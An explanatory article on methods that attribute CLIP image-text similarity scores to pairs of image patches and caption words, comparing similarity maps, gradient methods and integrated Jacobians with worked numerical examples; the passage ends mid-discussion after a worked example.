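# Linking Image Regions to Caption Words in CLIP Similarity Scores

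## What a CLIP score is and what it means to explain one

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network model that OpenAI published in 2021. It takes an image and a piece of text and returns one number, the similarity score, which should be high when the text fits the image and low when it does not. People use these scores to search a collection for the images that best match a typed query, and to sort images into categories. To sort images, the user writes a short text for each category, and each image goes into the category whose text scores highest.

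CLIP is a dual encoder, a model that uses a separate network to turn each of two inputs into a vector (a list of numbers) and scores the pair by comparing the vectors. Dual encoders are still in use. The company Mistral released one with 1.2 billion parameters in November 2026 and compared it with 13 other open models in *Clipstral* (2026).

A CLIP score doesn't show which parts of the image and caption produced it. If a photograph and the caption "a dog on a sofa" score 0.30, the dog, the sofa, or a line of print in the corner of the picture may have raised the score. Researchers have developed methods that divide the score among pairs of image regions and caption words, and they usually draw the result as a heatmap over the image. The heatmap may not accurately describe what the model computes. Even if it does, a region linked to a word may not show the thing the word names.

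### From an image and a caption to one number

Nearly all current dual encoders use a vision transformer on the image side, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 49 patches when P is 32, and 196 when P is 16. The model multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts a class token, an extra vector that corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence.

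The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. After the last layer, the network keeps only the class token's vector, which has gathered information from across the image.

CLIP's text encoder processes the caption in a similar way. It splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds a marker at each end. In self-attention, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the end marker can draw on the whole caption. Its final vector therefore represents the text. Separate learned matrices then map the image vector and the caption vector into a common space.

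Engineers call the reduction from many vectors to one "pooling", and models differ in how they do it. Clipstral takes the largest value in each dimension across all the patch vectors, where CLIP relies on the class token. In every case the result is one vector *v* for the image and one vector *t* for the caption. After scaling both to length one, the model computes the cosine of the angle between them:

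$$s = v \cdot t = \sum_k v_k t_k$$

The cosine lies between −1 and 1. Some systems multiply it by a learned constant.

No information passes between the two encoders before this last step. The image vector therefore doesn't depend on the caption, and a search service can compute the vectors for its whole collection once and store them. This separation makes a score harder to explain, because no component of the model relates a particular word to a particular patch. A patch affects the score only through what self-attention carries from it into the class token, a path that *TraceCLIP* (2026) examines in detail. The shortcut of comparing each final patch vector with the caption vector can mislead badly. In the models that *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) covers, the patches that show the object in question tend to rank low in similarity to the text.

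### What the training rewards

OpenAI's researchers collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. They then switched to the easier task of working out which whole text in a batch belongs to which image (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

With B pairs in a batch there are B² possible combinations, of which B are real. Training raises the scores of the real pairs and lowers the scores of the rest. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion combinations. If *sᵢⱼ* is the cosine for image *i* and caption *j*, the quantity that training minimises, the contrastive loss, is

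$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{-\log p_i-\log q_i}{2},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ij})},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ji})}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*, out of all the captions in the batch, and *qᵢ* is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption *i*. The cosines are multiplied by γ, a learned number, so that small differences between them have a larger effect on these probabilities. CLIP's developers capped γ at 100 to keep training stable.

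CLIP is trained to match whole images with whole captions. Its loss has no term for a patch or a word, and the training data include no boxes around objects, so any link between a single word and a single region is a by-product of that matching. Suppose a photograph shows a tennis match and its caption mentions a racket. A model that picks the right caption because of the green court lowers the loss as much as one that picks it because of the racket. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this objective may give too little supervision to separate objects that usually appear together.

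Some newer models are also trained on image regions. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) attached an extra network to the patch vectors during training. It learned to predict a box's coordinates from a phrase describing the region, and to write a caption for a given box. An automatic detector supplied the boxes, and the released model omits the extra network. SigLIP 2's image encoder was therefore trained on regions, but the part of its loss that shapes the similarity score still compares whole images with whole captions.

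### Why the values belong to pairs

Every term in the sum for *s* multiplies a number from the image by a number from the caption. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, spell out the consequence for the simplest case, in which the encoder is a single matrix *W* applied to both inputs *x* and *x′*:

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'}\rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

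Here the score is a sum of terms that each depend on a pair of input features, one from the text and one from the image. An additive score, *f*(text) + *g*(image), would be useless for search. It would rank any set of captions in the same order for every image, because *g*(image) would add the same amount to every caption's score.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, demonstrated the gap with artificial data. They generated pairs of random vectors and trained models to predict whether the dot product of each pair was positive. An additive model got 52.8% right, close to guessing, while a neural network got 99.0%. When they replaced the neural network's predictions with their closest additive approximation, accuracy fell to 53.8%.

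A single-input map assigns one importance value to each patch or to each token. It can show that a patch mattered for the caption, but not which word it mattered for. An interaction map assigns a value to each patch-token pair, so a CLIP model with 196 patches and a 30-token caption has 5,880 values.

The result above does not fully apply to real encoders, because they are not single matrices. A patch may raise the score slightly regardless of the caption, and a word may do so regardless of the image. A full explanation of the score must include these separate effects as well as those of patch-word pairs.

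### An interaction from four scores

The definition of an interaction needs four runs of the model. Take one patch that shows part of the dog and the word "dog" in the caption. To mask either of them is to replace it with something uninformative, such as a black square for the patch or a padding token for the word. Researchers call the replacement a reference input. With invented numbers, the four scores might be:

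| | Word present | Word masked |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch present** | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| **Patch masked** | 0.22 | 0.21 |

With both masked, the score is 0.21, which comes from everything else in the picture and the caption. Restoring only the patch lifts it to 0.24, so the patch has a main effect of 0.03. Restoring only the word lifts it to 0.22, a main effect of 0.01. If the two contributed independently, restoring both would give 0.21 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.25. The actual score is 0.30, and the interaction is the surplus:

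$$0.30 - 0.22 - 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.05$$

The patch adds 0.08 to the score when the word is present and 0.03 when it is absent, and the interaction is the difference, 0.05. Calculating from the word's effect gives the same result, since the word adds 0.06 with the patch and 0.01 without it. An interaction can also be negative. If the score with both present had been 0.23, the interaction would have been −0.02, meaning that the patch and the word together raised the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

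The example also shows why masking one input at a time can mislead. Masking only the patch lowers the score by 0.08, and someone might credit all of that drop to the patch. Masking only the word lowers the score by 0.06. The two drops add up to 0.14, which is more than the 0.09 drop from masking both, because adding them counts the interaction twice.

These numbers depend on two choices. The first is the reference input that replaces the masked content, since a black square and a blurred patch can give different scores. The second is which other patches and words are left in place. The example kept all of them, so if neighbouring patches also show the dog, masking one patch may barely change the score. The interaction between that patch and "dog" would then be small, even though the dog matters a great deal to the score.

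The main methods differ in these choices. Integrated Jacobians, the gradient-based method of Moeller and colleagues, takes the same four-score difference for the entire image and caption and divides it among the pairs. FIxLIP, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fits main effects and interactions to the scores of many masked versions of the input.

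### Sensible, faithful and grounded

When a heatmap highlights the dog in an image for the word "dog", people tend to accept several claims at once, each of which needs its own evidence.

Saying that the map looks sensible describes how viewers judge it. A person could paint the dog's outline by hand, and it would look right to everyone without containing any information about CLIP.

A map is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. Faithfulness can be tested, because a map of main effects and interactions implies a predicted score for every masked version of the input. Baniecki and colleagues define faithfulness by the squared difference between these predictions and the model's actual scores. No current method guarantees a faithful map, and Moeller and colleagues warn against treating their own maps as "guaranteed robust and faithful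 explanations". A faithful map may also look absurd, since it should highlight the wallpaper if the model relies on it.

A model grounds a word when it matches the word to the image region that shows what the word names. A map can be evidence of grounding only if it is faithful. Even a faithful map may not show grounding, because the model may have learned other kinds of links between words and regions.

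People who look at a scene and hear "the boy will eat" look at the cake before it is mentioned. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) used integrated Jacobians to compute interaction maps for the 18 images from the original gaze study. For each image they compared two sentences that ended in the same noun, one with a verb that fits a single object in the scene ("eat") and one with a verb that fits several ("move"). They added up the map values of the words before the noun. In all four CLIP models they analysed, "eat" shifted more weight to the cake than "move" did. When they included the noun, the difference between the verbs nearly disappeared. They had left out a fifth model, whose maps gave the target object negative values from the verb onward.

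If these maps are faithful, pairing "eat" with the cake's patches does raise the score, but the link is not grounding, because "eat" does not name the cake. Shankar and colleagues think the models may have learned a fixed association between verb and object from captions in which the two occur together, though their design cannot separate this from a prediction based on the whole sentence. They also ran each complete sentence through the model, so the value for "eat" is its share of a score to which "cake" also contributed. Such an association is useful to a model trained to pick the right caption, but it becomes a problem when someone takes the highlighted cake as proof that the model has matched a word to its referent.

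Associations of this kind can also lead a model to a correct output through a feature other than the one that should matter. In machine learning this is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but, as *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* recounts, was picking up tiny signals from his handler and audience.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, studied an image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. Their heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where about a fifth of the horse images in the dataset had a source tag. To check this finding, they cut out the tag, which greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Kauffmann,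 Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, later showed that similarity models have the same weakness. CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both contained the same logo.

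## Maps from patch embeddings and single-input gradients

The cheapest maps use the final patch vectors, which CLIP itself discards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, passed each patch vector through the matrix that CLIP applies to the class token, then took its cosine with the text vector. They named the result the Image-Text Similarity Map:

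$$M_{ij} = \frac{(W p_i)\cdot t_j}{\lVert W p_i\rVert\,\lVert t_j\rVert}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the output vector of patch *i*, *W* is the matrix that maps image vectors into the common space, and *tⱼ* is a text vector in that space. In the original version, each *tⱼ* represents a whole text, usually the name of a category. When Moeller and colleagues compared the map with their own method, they used the output vector of each caption token instead. This gives a value for every patch-token pair, so the result has the same shape as an interaction map, and it requires one run of each encoder.

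The resemblance is misleading because these values are not parts of the similarity score. Replacing all the final patch vectors with random numbers would change neither the score nor the training loss, so training never directly pushes a final patch vector towards a text or away from one. Training does shape the patch vectors in earlier layers, but only to supply information to the class token, not to match words. The same is true of the final vectors of all caption tokens except the end marker.

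Li and colleagues found that the maps were often reversed, with the background brighter than the object. This happened with both vision transformers and convolutional networks, an older type of image model. They suspected the image encoder and replaced it with DINO, a model that learns from images without captions and separates objects well, but the maps stayed reversed. They then kept CLIP's encoder fixed and trained new output matrices with different kinds of pooling. The maps were reversed with average pooling but not with max pooling. They concluded that averaging lets features of the object end up at background positions. One of their remedies was to subtract the map from 1, which puts the bright area in a better place but still doesn't make the map's values part of the score.

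### Changing the attention to get a cleaner map

A year later the same group proposed CLIP Surgery, which changes how information moves between patches. In ordinary self-attention, a layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The update for position *i* is a weighted sum of values:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

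The softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1, and *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the weights in the last layer often made patches draw on regions with different content, such as the background behind an object. CLIP Surgery replaces *qᵢ · kⱼ* with *vᵢ · vⱼ*. Each patch then draws mostly on itself and on patches that resemble it.

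The modified attention runs on a second path beside the original one, starting at a chosen layer. This path skips the feed-forward networks, the parts of a transformer that process each vector separately. The group had measured the cosine similarity between each part's output for the class token and the names of objects in the picture. For the last feed-forward network it was 0.12, lower than the model's average final score for objects that were absent.

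A further step removes bright spots that appear whatever the text is. When Li and colleagues entered an empty string, they got nearly the same spots as with real labels. They therefore average the patch-text products over a list of texts, giving more weight to texts that score high for the image, and subtract this average from every map, so the map for "dog" depends on the other texts on the list.

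CLIP Surgery's developers present it as an explanation of the original model because it needs no training. But the score comes from the unmodified network, while the map comes from a network with the same weights and a different calculation. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that the features highlighted in such a map may play no part in the prediction. More recently, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) used CLIP Surgery in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* to find visual features, such as roads and landmarks, that match vectors representing places on Earth.

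### Working backwards from the score

Gradient methods start from the score. A gradient measures how much the score would change if a number inside the network changed slightly, so numbers that don't affect the score have a gradient of zero.

GAME, short for Generic Attention-Model Explainability, applies this idea to the attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, designed it for several kinds of transformer. Each attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation with their own weights. For every head *h*, GAME multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

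$$\bar A = \mathrm{mean}_h\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{h}} \odot A^{h}\right)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The sign ⊙ means that the multiplication goes entry by entry. The matrix *R* records how much each position has drawn on each other position so far. It starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer every vector holds only its own content, and each layer then updates it. After two layers it equals

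$$R = I + \bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_2\bar A_1$$

The last term covers indirect routes. Suppose patch 9 draws on patch 5 in the first layer with a value of 0.2, and the class token draws on patch 9 in the second layer with a value of 0.3. This route adds 0.06 to the importance of patch 5. At the end, the class token's row of *R* gives one value per patch. The same procedure in the text encoder gives one value per token, read from the end marker's row.

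Zhao and colleagues report that CLIP's attention is so concentrated on a few positions that GAME's maps are hard to interpret. Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, doesn't use attention weights. It takes the feature maps of a convolutional network, weights each channel (one entry of the vector at every position) by its average gradient, and adds the channels up. A transformer has no single equivalent of those feature maps. CLIP's final patch vectors have no gradient, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the vectors from one layer earlier when they tried Grad-CAM. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places within a layer to take the features from, and each gives the heatmap a different meaning. They examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a similar method on vision transformers, and most didn't fully explain how they had adapted it.

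Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses the point in the last layer where the class token collects information from the patches. If *o* is the attention output for the class token, the importance of patch *i* is

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\right), \qquad w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}$$

The weight *w_c* measures how strongly channel *c* of this output affects the score, *v_ic* is patch *i*'s value in that channel, and *λᵢ* measures how much the class token draws on the patch. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a patch that lowers the score looks the same as one that has no effect.

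The natural choice for *λᵢ* is the actual attention weight. With a single head, the chain rule then makes the sum in brackets equal to the attention weight times its gradient, which is what GAME computes for the class token in that layer. Zhao and colleagues found that this choice highlighted only a few isolated patches, so they instead used the product of the class token's query and the patch's key, rescaled from 0 to 1. They also ran the layer with one head instead of CLIP's twelve, because twelve heads also highlighted some of the object's surroundings.

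Both changes make the maps cleaner but less faithful to the model's own calculation. The softmax exaggerates differences between patches, so a patch can have a fairly high rescaled product even though almost none of its content reached the class token. The surroundings that disappear from the map with a single head may have contributed to the real score. Grad-ECLIP still did better than the earlier methods in most of its developers' tests of deleting and inserting highlighted pixels. It took 0.017 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 6.2 seconds for RISE, which masks the image many times.

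For captions, Grad-ECLIP does the same calculation from the end marker and adds up the results from the last eight layers. This gives a second single-input map, so the two maps don't show which highlighted word corresponds to which highlighted region.

### Running the method one word at a time

A common workaround is to replace the caption with the word of interest. To find the region for "dog" in "a dog on a sofa", the user enters "dog" as the whole caption and draws the image map. Zhao and colleagues made maps this way for single nouns and verbs. In a photograph of a person in the snow, the map for "holding" centred on the hands and the map for "standing" on the legs.

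This procedure explains the score of the caption "dog", which is a different number from the score of the full caption. The text vector *t* enters the map through the channel weights. If *u* is the image vector after scaling to length one, the score is *u · t*, and

$$w_c = \sum_k t_k\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial o_c}$$

A new caption gives a new *t*, and so new weights for every channel. The shortcut would be harmless if the full caption's vector were a weighted sum of its words' vectors. Because the channel weights are proportional to *t*, the full map would then be the same weighted sum of the one-word maps, ignoring the ReLU. CLIP's text encoder doesn't combine words this way, because it processes each word in the context of the words before it, such as "dog" after "hot" in "hot dog".

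For short phrases, the approximation can be close. Zhao and colleagues compared the map for a phrase, such as an adjective with a noun, with the sum of the maps for its separate words, and the average cosine was at least 0.95. However, this compares the maps' overall shape and doesn't give a word's share of the score in a longer caption.

The workaround can't detect that share. It produces the same map of "dog" for "a dog on a sofa" and "a sofa without a dog" because it ignores the other words. The map may be bright even where "dog" lowers the full caption's score. It can help a user find a dog, but explaining the original score requires the whole caption.

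### Finding caption words that lower the score

GAME and Grad-ECLIP discard negative values, but Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) at the Korean company Naver showed in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* that the negative values for caption words are useful. Their method, CLIP4DM, keeps the full caption and looks for words that don't fit the image. It uses GAME's calculation in the text encoder without the step that sets negative products to zero.

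Allowing negative entries also required changing how layers are combined. GAME multiplies matrices from successive layers, and two negative entries can multiply to a positive value that is hard to interpret. CLIP4DM averages the matrices of the last three layers instead. It then takes the end marker's row, averages the values of the tokens in each word, and flags any word whose average falls below a threshold just under zero. For one picture with the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope", it flagged "snowboard".

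Nam and colleagues tested CLIP4DM on FOIL, a set of captions in which one noun has been swapped for a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "car". They took the word with the lowest value to be the wrong noun. With a large CLIP model, this identified the wrong noun in 83.6% of cases, compared with 40.0% for ALOHa, a system that combines several large models and also uses reference captions. On a related set with a wider range of objects, CLIP4DM identified 71.6% and ran 44 times as fast as ALOHa.

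FOIL is a favourable test, because every altered caption has exactly one wrong noun and Nam and colleagues used some FOIL training captions to choose their settings. They also tested 400 captions that AI models had written and people had checked for errors. On these, CLIP4DM picked out an error 34.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for ALOHa. Combining the negative values with the similarity score worked slightly worse than the similarity score alone for judging whether one of these captions contained an error. The method also doesn't identify image regions, so a user learns that "snowboard" lowers the score but not which part of the picture is responsible.

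### What each patch adds to the class token

The class token's attention update is a sum with one term per position, so it is possible to isolate a patch's term without using a gradient. *TraceCLIP* defines the contribution of patch *i* in a given layer as

$$C_i = \sum_{h} W_{\text{proj}}\left(A^{h}_{0i}\,W^{h}_{OV}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\right)$$

*xᵢ* is the patch's vector as it enters the layer, and LN is a standard rescaling of its entries. The matrix *W_OV* combines the head's value and output matrices, and *A₀ᵢ* is the class token's attention weight on the patch. *W_proj* maps the result into the space that images and texts share. The product *Cᵢ · t* measures how far the patch moves the class token towards a text, and it can be negative.

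This is close to Grad-ECLIP with the real attention weights and all the heads left in. It is much better at finding objects than the Image-Text Similarity Map. In the smaller of two CLIP models, its strongest patch fell inside the box around the named object 65.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the final patch vectors.

*TraceCLIP* also tested where the final patch vectors lose this information, by averaging the vectors inside a human-drawn box and checking whether the closest category name was correct. Directly after the last attention operation, it was correct for 35.7% of boxes. Accuracy fell to 15.1% after the network added each patch's earlier vector back in, as transformers do after every attention operation, and to 11.3% after the last feed-forward network. Replacing the feed-forward network's output with its average over all patches did not improve accuracy, so that network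 was not the main cause of the loss. These results point to a different step from the pooling that Li and colleagues blamed in 2022, although their experiments retrained part of the model and those in *TraceCLIP* did not.

The contributions don't add up to the similarity score because the class token also carries content from earlier layers, and it passes through a feed-forward network and a final normalisation before CLIP compares it with the text. By the last layer, each patch's vector has also mixed with the others many times, so, as Moeller and colleagues note, it no longer belongs strictly to the input at its position. This applies to Grad-ECLIP as well. *TraceCLIP* uses the contributions to label image regions with category names, so in practice it relies on short texts, as the one-word workaround does.

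### Adding an uncertainty estimate

Most of these maps have a brightest patch even when the named object isn't in the picture, and rescaling the values for display can make that patch look as convincing as a real match. Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, address this by training a small network on top of a frozen CLIP model. It receives the patch vectors, the text vector and a Grad-ECLIP map. For each patch it outputs an amount of evidence that the patch belongs to the described object, *e⁺*, and an amount that it doesn't, *e⁻*. These set the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

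$$\alpha = 1+e^+,\quad \beta = 1+e^-,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\quad \text{vacuity}=\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The mean estimates how much of the patch the object covers, and the vacuity measures the lack of evidence. With no evidence either way, the mean is 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. With nine units of evidence on each side, the mean is still 0.5 but the vacuity is 0.1, which suggests that the patch lies on the object's edge. An ordinary heatmap would show both patches in the same colour. If no patch has much evidence, PROVE classifies the object as probably absent.

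The network learns from outlines of the described objects and from examples where the object is missing, where it is trained to keep the evidence near zero. Its uncertainty is therefore about where the object is. If CLIP scored "horse" highly because of a source tag in the corner, a well-trained PROVE map should still highlight the horse with low vacuity, and the user would see no sign of the tag's influence.

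## Splitting the score with integrated Jacobians

Unlike the methods in the previous section, integrated Jacobians divides the unmodified model's score for the full caption among patch-token pairs, giving each pair a positive or negative value.

Moeller and colleagues built their method on integrated gradients, which averages a single-input model's gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023), Möller, Nikolaev and Padó had already derived the formula for models that compare two sentences. BiLRP, by Eberle and colleagues, has a similar form but traces the score backwards with fixed rules for each type of layer.

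### From four scores to a matrix

Call the image *a* and the caption *b*, and let *g* and *h* be the two encoders, including the final scaling to length one. The score is

$$f(a,b) = g(a)\cdot h(b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$$

where *k* runs over the dimensions of the common space. The method also needs two reference inputs. Moeller and colleagues use a black image, *r_a*, and a sequence of padding tokens, *r_b*. They start from the four-score difference of the dog example, applied to the whole image and the whole caption:

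$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

To divide Δ among the parts of the two inputs, they rewrite it as an integral. The change in a function between two points equals the integral of its derivative along a path between them. Applying this rule once for the caption and once for the image gives

$$\Delta = \int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

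Here *x* moves from the black image to the real one and *y* moves from the padding to the caption. The indices *i* and *j* run over features, the individual numbers that make up each input. The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of image feature *i* on the score changes as text feature *j* changes. If the score is additive, meaning that image and text contribute separately, this derivative is zero everywhere and there is nothing to divide among pairs of features.

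For a general two-input model this integral would be expensive, because 50 positions on each path make 2,500 combinations. In a dual encoder, *g* depends only on *x* and *h* depends only on *y*, so the mixed derivative is a sum of products:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$$

The double integral then separates into one integral per encoder, so the calculation needs 50 positions for the image and 50 for the caption. This separation fails for models whose encoders exchange information before the comparison.

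The path for the image is the straight line *x*(α) = *r_a* + α(*a* − *r_a*), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this line each feature changes at a constant rate, (*a* − *r_a*)ᵢ, which can move outside the integral. What remains inside is the average derivative along the path:

$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial g_k(x(n/N))}{\partial x_i}$$

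*N* is the number of steps in the numerical approximation. A table of all the partial derivatives of a function with several outputs is its Jacobian, so *Jᵃ* is an integrated Jacobian. The same calculation for the caption gives *Jᵇ*, and together they give the value of each pair of features:

$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\right)(b-r_b)_j, \qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij} = \Delta$$

The entries of *A* add up to Δ, apart from the numerical error. They add up to the score itself only if the three terms that involve a reference input are close to zero.

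### An example with two features on each side

Suppose the image and the caption consist of two numbers each, with *a* = (1, 2) and *b* = (1, 1), and the encoders are

$$g(a) = (a_1,\; a_2^2), \qquad h(b) = (b_1,\; b_1+b_2)$$

The image vector is (1, 4), the caption vector is (1, 2), and the score is 1·1 + 4·2 = 9. With zeros as reference inputs, all three reference terms are zero, so the pair values should add up to 9.

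Most of the derivatives are constant. The exception is the derivative of *a₂²*, which rises from 0 to 4 as the second image feature goes from 0 to 2, and averages 2. The integrated Jacobians are therefore

$$J^a = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^b = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the second image feature and the first text feature, the formula gives 2 × (0·1 + 2·1) × 1 = 4. The table shows all four values, along with the results of using the derivative at the end of the path instead of the average.

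| Pair | Average along the path | Derivative at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *a₁* and *b₁* | 1 | 1 |
| *a₁* and *b₂* | 0 | 0 |
| *a₂* and *b₁* | 4 | 8 |
| *a₂* and *b₂* | 4 | 8 |
| **Sum** | **9** | **17** |

The pair *a₁* and *b₂* gets zero because *a₁* affects only the first dimension of the common space and *b₂* affects only the second.

The right-hand column corresponds to Interaction-CAM, which Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis proposed in 2023 as a version of Grad-CAM for pairs. Moeller and colleagues show that it is a special case of their formula with *N* = 1 and zeros as references. They call a single step the worst possible approximation to the integral, which fits Interaction-CAM's weaker results in their deletion and localisation tests.

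Rescaling the map would not fix the error, because the error affects some pairs and not others. The pair *a₁* and *b₁* accounts for a ninth of the true total but only a seventeenth of the endpoint total. The endpoint derivative can also be too small. If an encoder's output rises steeply and then levels off, the derivative at the end is close to zero even though the feature changed the output a lot.

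More steps reduce the error quickly. In this example the sum with *N* steps is 9 + 8/*N*, so it is 17 with one step and 9.16 with 50.

### From single numbers to patches and words

A transformer represents each patch and each token as a vector with hundreds of numbers. If the image has *H* × *W* patches with *D_a* numbers each, and the caption has *S* tokens with *D_b* numbers each, *A* has *H* × *W* × *D_a* × *S* × *D_b* entries. An earlier version of the CLIP paper, *Explaining Vision-Language Similarities in Dual Encoders with Feature-Pair Attributions* (Möller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), calls this size intractable. OpenAI's base-size CLIP with 16-pixel patches splits an image into 196 patches and uses 768 numbers for each patch and 512 for each token. With a 30-token caption, *A* would have 2.3 billion entries and take up about 9 gigabytes at four bytes each.

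Few users would want these entries anyway, since a single number inside a patch vector has no obvious meaning. The entries are parts of one sum, so we can add up all those for the same patch and token. This gives an array of *H* × *W* × *S* values, one for each patch-token pair, or 5,880 in the example.

A user can turn this array into a heatmap in two ways. They can select a phrase, such as "a dog", and add up its tokens' values for each patch, which gives one number per patch to draw over the image. Or they can select a box in the image and add up its patches' values for each token, which shows how each word of the caption interacts with that region. Drawing another heatmap doesn't require running the model again. In the two-feature example, selecting the whole caption gives the image features the values 1 and 8, and selecting only the second image feature gives the text features the values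 4 and 4.

The heatmaps look smoother than the data behind them because the software interpolates between patch values to cover the full image. A colour boundary that seems to follow the outline of a dog's ear can't reflect detail finer than a patch.

Before comparing the maps with human gaze, Shankar and colleagues set all negative values to zero, because they considered them unreliable, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. The resulting maps show how the positive values are distributed over the image, but no longer how much any pair adds to the score.

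### What a caption can and cannot change

The formula for *A* has a simpler form once the features are grouped by patch and token. For patch *p* and token *q*, define two vectors in the common space:

$$\phi_{p,k} = \sum_{i\in p} (a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}, \qquad \psi_{q,k} = \sum_{j\in q} J^b_{kj}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

The value of the pair is their dot product:

$$A_{pq} = \phi_p\cdot\psi_q$$

The method assigns each patch *p* a vector φ_p, which is the patch's share of the change from the black image's vector to the real image's vector. These vectors add up to *g*(*a*) − *g*(*r_a*) when every position in the sequence is included. Likewise, the token vectors add up to *h*(*b*) − *h*(*r_b*).

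The patch vectors φ_p are computed without the caption, and the token vectors ψ_q without the image. Two captions for the same photograph therefore produce different maps only because their token vectors differ.

Two patches with the same φ get the same value for every word of every caption. Suppose a photograph shows two similar dogs, one beside a bicycle, and the caption is "the dog next to the bicycle". The map can favour the correct dog only if its patch vectors differ from the other dog's in a way that matters for these words. The model must therefore have added information about the bicycle to that dog's patch vectors while encoding the image.

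The token vector of "dog", by contrast, can change when another word in the caption changes, and with it the map for "dog".

Adding the token vectors of a phrase gives a single vector ψ, and the phrase's heatmap consists of the dot products φ_p · ψ. This heatmap is the same as an integrated-gradients map of the image for the number *g*(*x*) · ψ. The one-word workaround replaces ψ with the vector of "dog" as a separate caption. With integrated Jacobians, ψ is the share of the full caption's vector that belongs to "dog", which can change with the rest of the caption.

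### How far the sum is from the score

The values add up to Δ, which is close to the score only if three other scores are near zero: the black image with the caption, the actual image with the padding, and the black image with the padding. Moeller and colleagues state this condition for CLIP but don't report measured values for the three scores.

With invented numbers, suppose the photograph and its caption score 0.30, the black image and the caption score 0.18, the photograph and the padding score 0.20, and the two references score 0.17. Then

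$$\Delta = 0.30 - 0.18 - 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.09$$

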